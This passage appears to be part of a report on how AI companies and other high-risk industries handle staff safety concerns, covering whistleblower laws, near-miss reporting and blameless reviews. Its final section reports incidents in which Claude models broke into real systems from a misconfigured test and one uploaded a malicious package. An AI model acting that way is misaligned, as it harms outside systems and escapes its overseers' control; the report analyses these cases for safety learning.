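The NRC also surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there in 2014, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. These results are good, but the sample was favourable because the NRC didn't survey anyone who had left in frustration.

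#### Reported retaliation

Other surveys were much less encouraging. In 1994 some employees thought filing was "suicidal to your career", according to an internal study released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The share of staff who considered it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. But in 2015 about a third still believed that using either formal process harmed a career, and about half didn't know whether it did.

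People who had used the processes often reported harm. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after formally objecting. In a later survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, everyone who answered felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. Utility Dive reported this from a leaked copy; the agency had blacked out the results in the version it released. Very few people answered, so the result shows only that some filers had bad experiences.

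Reprisal appears rarer in official complaints than in the surveys. The NRC study found about five reports of reprisal in three years. It suggests that people who suffer reprisal may not report it because they expect disbelief, inaction or further punishment. The true number is therefore probably higher than five, but the surveys may overcount by including some poor reviews that had nothing to do with the objection.

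Individual cases rarely show whether objecting led to a lower rating. In 2010 the inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower ratings just after objecting, but couldn't link the ratings to the objections. If one employee in five gets a lower rating in any given year, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of five people who file objections will get a lower rating by coincidence.

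After an employee reports a concern, a company could have someone outside her team check her performance reviews, pay and assignments for two years. It could also appoint an *ombudsman*, a neutral person who helps settle disputes informally. Harrison recommended an ombudsman after finding that NASA, the US Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer each had one.

### What AI companies promise

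AI companies have published less about how they handle concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. One criterion was *speak-up culture*, which measured whether the policy commits the company to letting staff report concerns safely. A score of 0% meant the policy didn't mention the subject, 50% meant moderate detail with important gaps, and 90% meant excellent, comprehensive detail.

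| Company | Score | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports to a named officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerns that officer |
| G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates | 90% | Anonymous reports and a promise to address them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing reporting channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
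| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government about imminent threats to public safety |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment in the framework against retaliation |

Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in ways that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic has since replaced the version that received the 90%.

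Stelling and colleagues report that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on speak-up culture. That can't be right, because the five companies in the table all scored above 10%, which leaves only seven. They report the same number for *risk culture*, meaning how far attention to risk is part of everyday work. NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, at 75%, partly because it interviews engineers about early signs of risk and runs regular safety drills.

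The assessors scored only the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. xAI's 75% for speak-up culture doesn't show that anyone there can safely object, and Stelling and colleagues note that the company released its Grok 4 model without a safety report it had committed to publish. A low score can also mislead. OpenAI's score leaves out its separate Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, which prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. The assessors also disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped G42 write the policy that earned 90%.

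The commitments in the table would cover receiving reports better than the steps that follow. None sets a deadline for a reply or lets the reporter appeal. Their scope can also be too narrow. Anthropic's channel was for breaches of its scaling policy, but an engineer with missing test records may know only that the result might be wrong, and not whether anyone has broken a rule.

OpenAI already had internal reporting channels when two employees warned its executives about monitoring, but the tests went ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine governance records and interview staff, which could help outsiders learn more about how such channels work.

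### Whom the law protects

#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant law for the leading American laboratories. It bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. However, it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

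An engineer whose job is to test a model's hacking ability would have a good claim to SB 53's special protection. One who builds training software or product features probably wouldn't, even if she found the problem herself, so many ordinary junior engineers are left out. For those near the boundary, a written job description that mentions safety testing could matter a great deal.

A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a *catastrophic risk*, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Four hundred missing records would rarely meet the first condition. They might meet the second if the company had published a promise to monitor every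 run, because the law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a breach.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and brief officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates meet the need for a reply, but the law doesn't require an independent assessor or an appeal.

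An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, either to the government or to someone with authority over them. An ordinary junior engineer would therefore have some protection if she reported a suspected breach of SB 53, but much less if she reported a danger that broke no law.

#### New York, Illinois and the European Union

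New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but it has no whistleblower rules of its own. New York's general labour law provides much of the missing protection. It covers employees of any rank who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They are usually expected to tell their employer before they go to a public body.

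Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects employees who report, in good faith, activity that is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, whatever their rank or duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported stay protected even if they turn out to be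 wrong.

The European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but European law may not protect her if her American employer fires her for using it.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it protect an ordinary junior engineer? |
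|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if her job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Yes, if she reports a suspected breach of law |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No, but the state's general labour law may |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027 | The state's general Whistleblower Act may |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Yes, if she works in the EU |

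These laws mostly help after the harm is done. An engineer who loses her job may win compensation a year or two later, but a lawsuit won't stop the release she objected to. Protection is also weaker for someone who goes to a journalist, and copying confidential files can create further legal trouble. Anyone thinking of going outside the company should speak to her own lawyer first, since the company's lawyers don't represent her.

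### Learning from near misses

Most mistakes in testing break no law and harm nobody. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an evaluation that ran for an hour with internet access left on, which the model never tried to use. An engineer who notices this has a strong reason to close the connection and say nothing, especially if she left it open herself.

Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. It had descended too early because the crew misunderstood their approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

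The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then invited pilots to report such events. Many pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, and now receives around 100,000 a year.

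#### Confidentiality and limited immunity

At least two analysts read each report. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, and add many of the reports to a public database. NASA also publishes a monthly safety bulletin based on the reports.

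The reporter gets limited immunity in return, which encourages people to admit mistakes. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she broke it unintentionally, no crime or accident was involved, she had no other violation in the previous five years, and she sent her report within ten days. Reports of crimes and accidents lose their confidentiality.

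An AI company could offer similar terms. An engineer who reported an open connection within two days would face no penalty unless she had opened it on purpose or tried to hide it. Someone outside her line of management would receive the report, remove her name and send the lesson to every team that runs similar tests.

Removing names from reports would protect AI engineers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but perhaps three people in a company run a particular evaluation, so colleagues could guess who wrote the report. In a system shared by several laboratories, the details of a test might also reveal the company. Its operators might have to combine several reports before publishing anything. They would also need to be independent of the companies and the regulators, as NASA is of the airlines and the FAA.

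#### Why counts don't measure risk

A company can't judge its safety from the number of reports it receives. Suppose it has 100 near misses in one year and staff report 10% of them. The next year it has 60, but staff trust the system more and report half. The number of reports triples, from 10 to 30, although near misses have fallen by 40%. A manager with a target for fewer reports would see this as failure, and could meet the target by making staff afraid to report.

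Reports are more useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong than for measuring how often they do. Three accounts of the same monitoring software failing on long runs would be enough reason to check it, regardless of the total number of reports.

Serou and colleagues found that researchers widely recommended incident-reporting systems for spreading safety lessons. They also write that hospitals have trouble doing this because staff fear punishment, often lack the time to learn from incidents as a team, and may not know which incidents to report or what will happen to a report. An AI company would need to give examples of what to report, keep the form short and tell people what it changed as a result.

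### Blameless review in software

Software companies often examine a failure through a *blameless review*, also called a blameless post-mortem. The people involved reconstruct what happened, what each person knew at the time and why their actions seemed sensible. They look for causes in how the work is organised rather than blaming individuals, because an engineer who expects punishment will leave out the most important details. They then agree on changes and assign each one to a named person with a date.

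GitLab, a company that hosts software code, published a well-known example in 2017. Late one night, an engineer trying to repair a database deleted the data on the wrong server, and users lost about six hours of work. GitLab's review, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, examined why one wrong command could do so much damage instead of blaming the engineer. The regular backups had been failing, but nobody knew because the company's mail system rejected the warning emails, and firing the engineer would have fixed neither problem.

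Serou and colleagues reviewed tools for learning from incidents, including debriefing, and concluded that the tools had a positive effect if teams used them soon after the incident and had an efficient facilitator. They also describe debriefings that give every member an equal chance to speak, which would help a junior engineer whose account differs from her lead's.

Blameless reviews can fail if managers still use them when deciding on promotions, because engineers will soon notice. They can also fail by blaming "the process" so vaguely that nobody has to change anything. They shouldn't protect someone who knowingly switched off a safeguard and hid it. Reviewers can ask whether another competent engineer might have acted the same way in the same situation, because if so, punishing this one won't prevent the next failure.

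### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems from a misconfigured test environment. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A more careful model might have stopped when it found signs of a real company's network.

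The September assessment is about why the models behaved as they did. A blameless review would give as much attention to the people and procedures behind the setting. Anthropic partly does this in its July account by blaming the misunderstanding with Irregular rather than whoever set up the test.

Outsiders still can't tell whether a junior engineer set up a test, noticed something odd or felt able to stop it. A fuller review would ask:

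- Who was supposed to confirm that the network was closed, and did that person know it?
- What did each company believe the other had agreed to check?
- Did anyone see a strange log entry between April and July, and whom did they tell?
- How much time did the schedule leave for checking the setup?
- Could the person running the test have stopped it without asking?

The answers would lead to different remedies. If nobody knew whose job the check was, the company should assign it. If someone noticed a strange entry and kept quiet, a checklist would help less than a safe way to report it. If the schedule left no time, even a conscientious engineer with a checklist might have skipped the check. The best remedy may be software that tries to reach the internet before each test and blocks the test if it connects, because that works even when people are tired or rushed.

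OpenAI's public account of its failure helped Anthropic find these incidents, as United's warning might have helped TWA. But OpenAI published it after real harm had occurred. If engineers at either company had noticed earlier that a test had an open connection the model never used, a shared system for reporting near misses could have prompted the same search months sooner.
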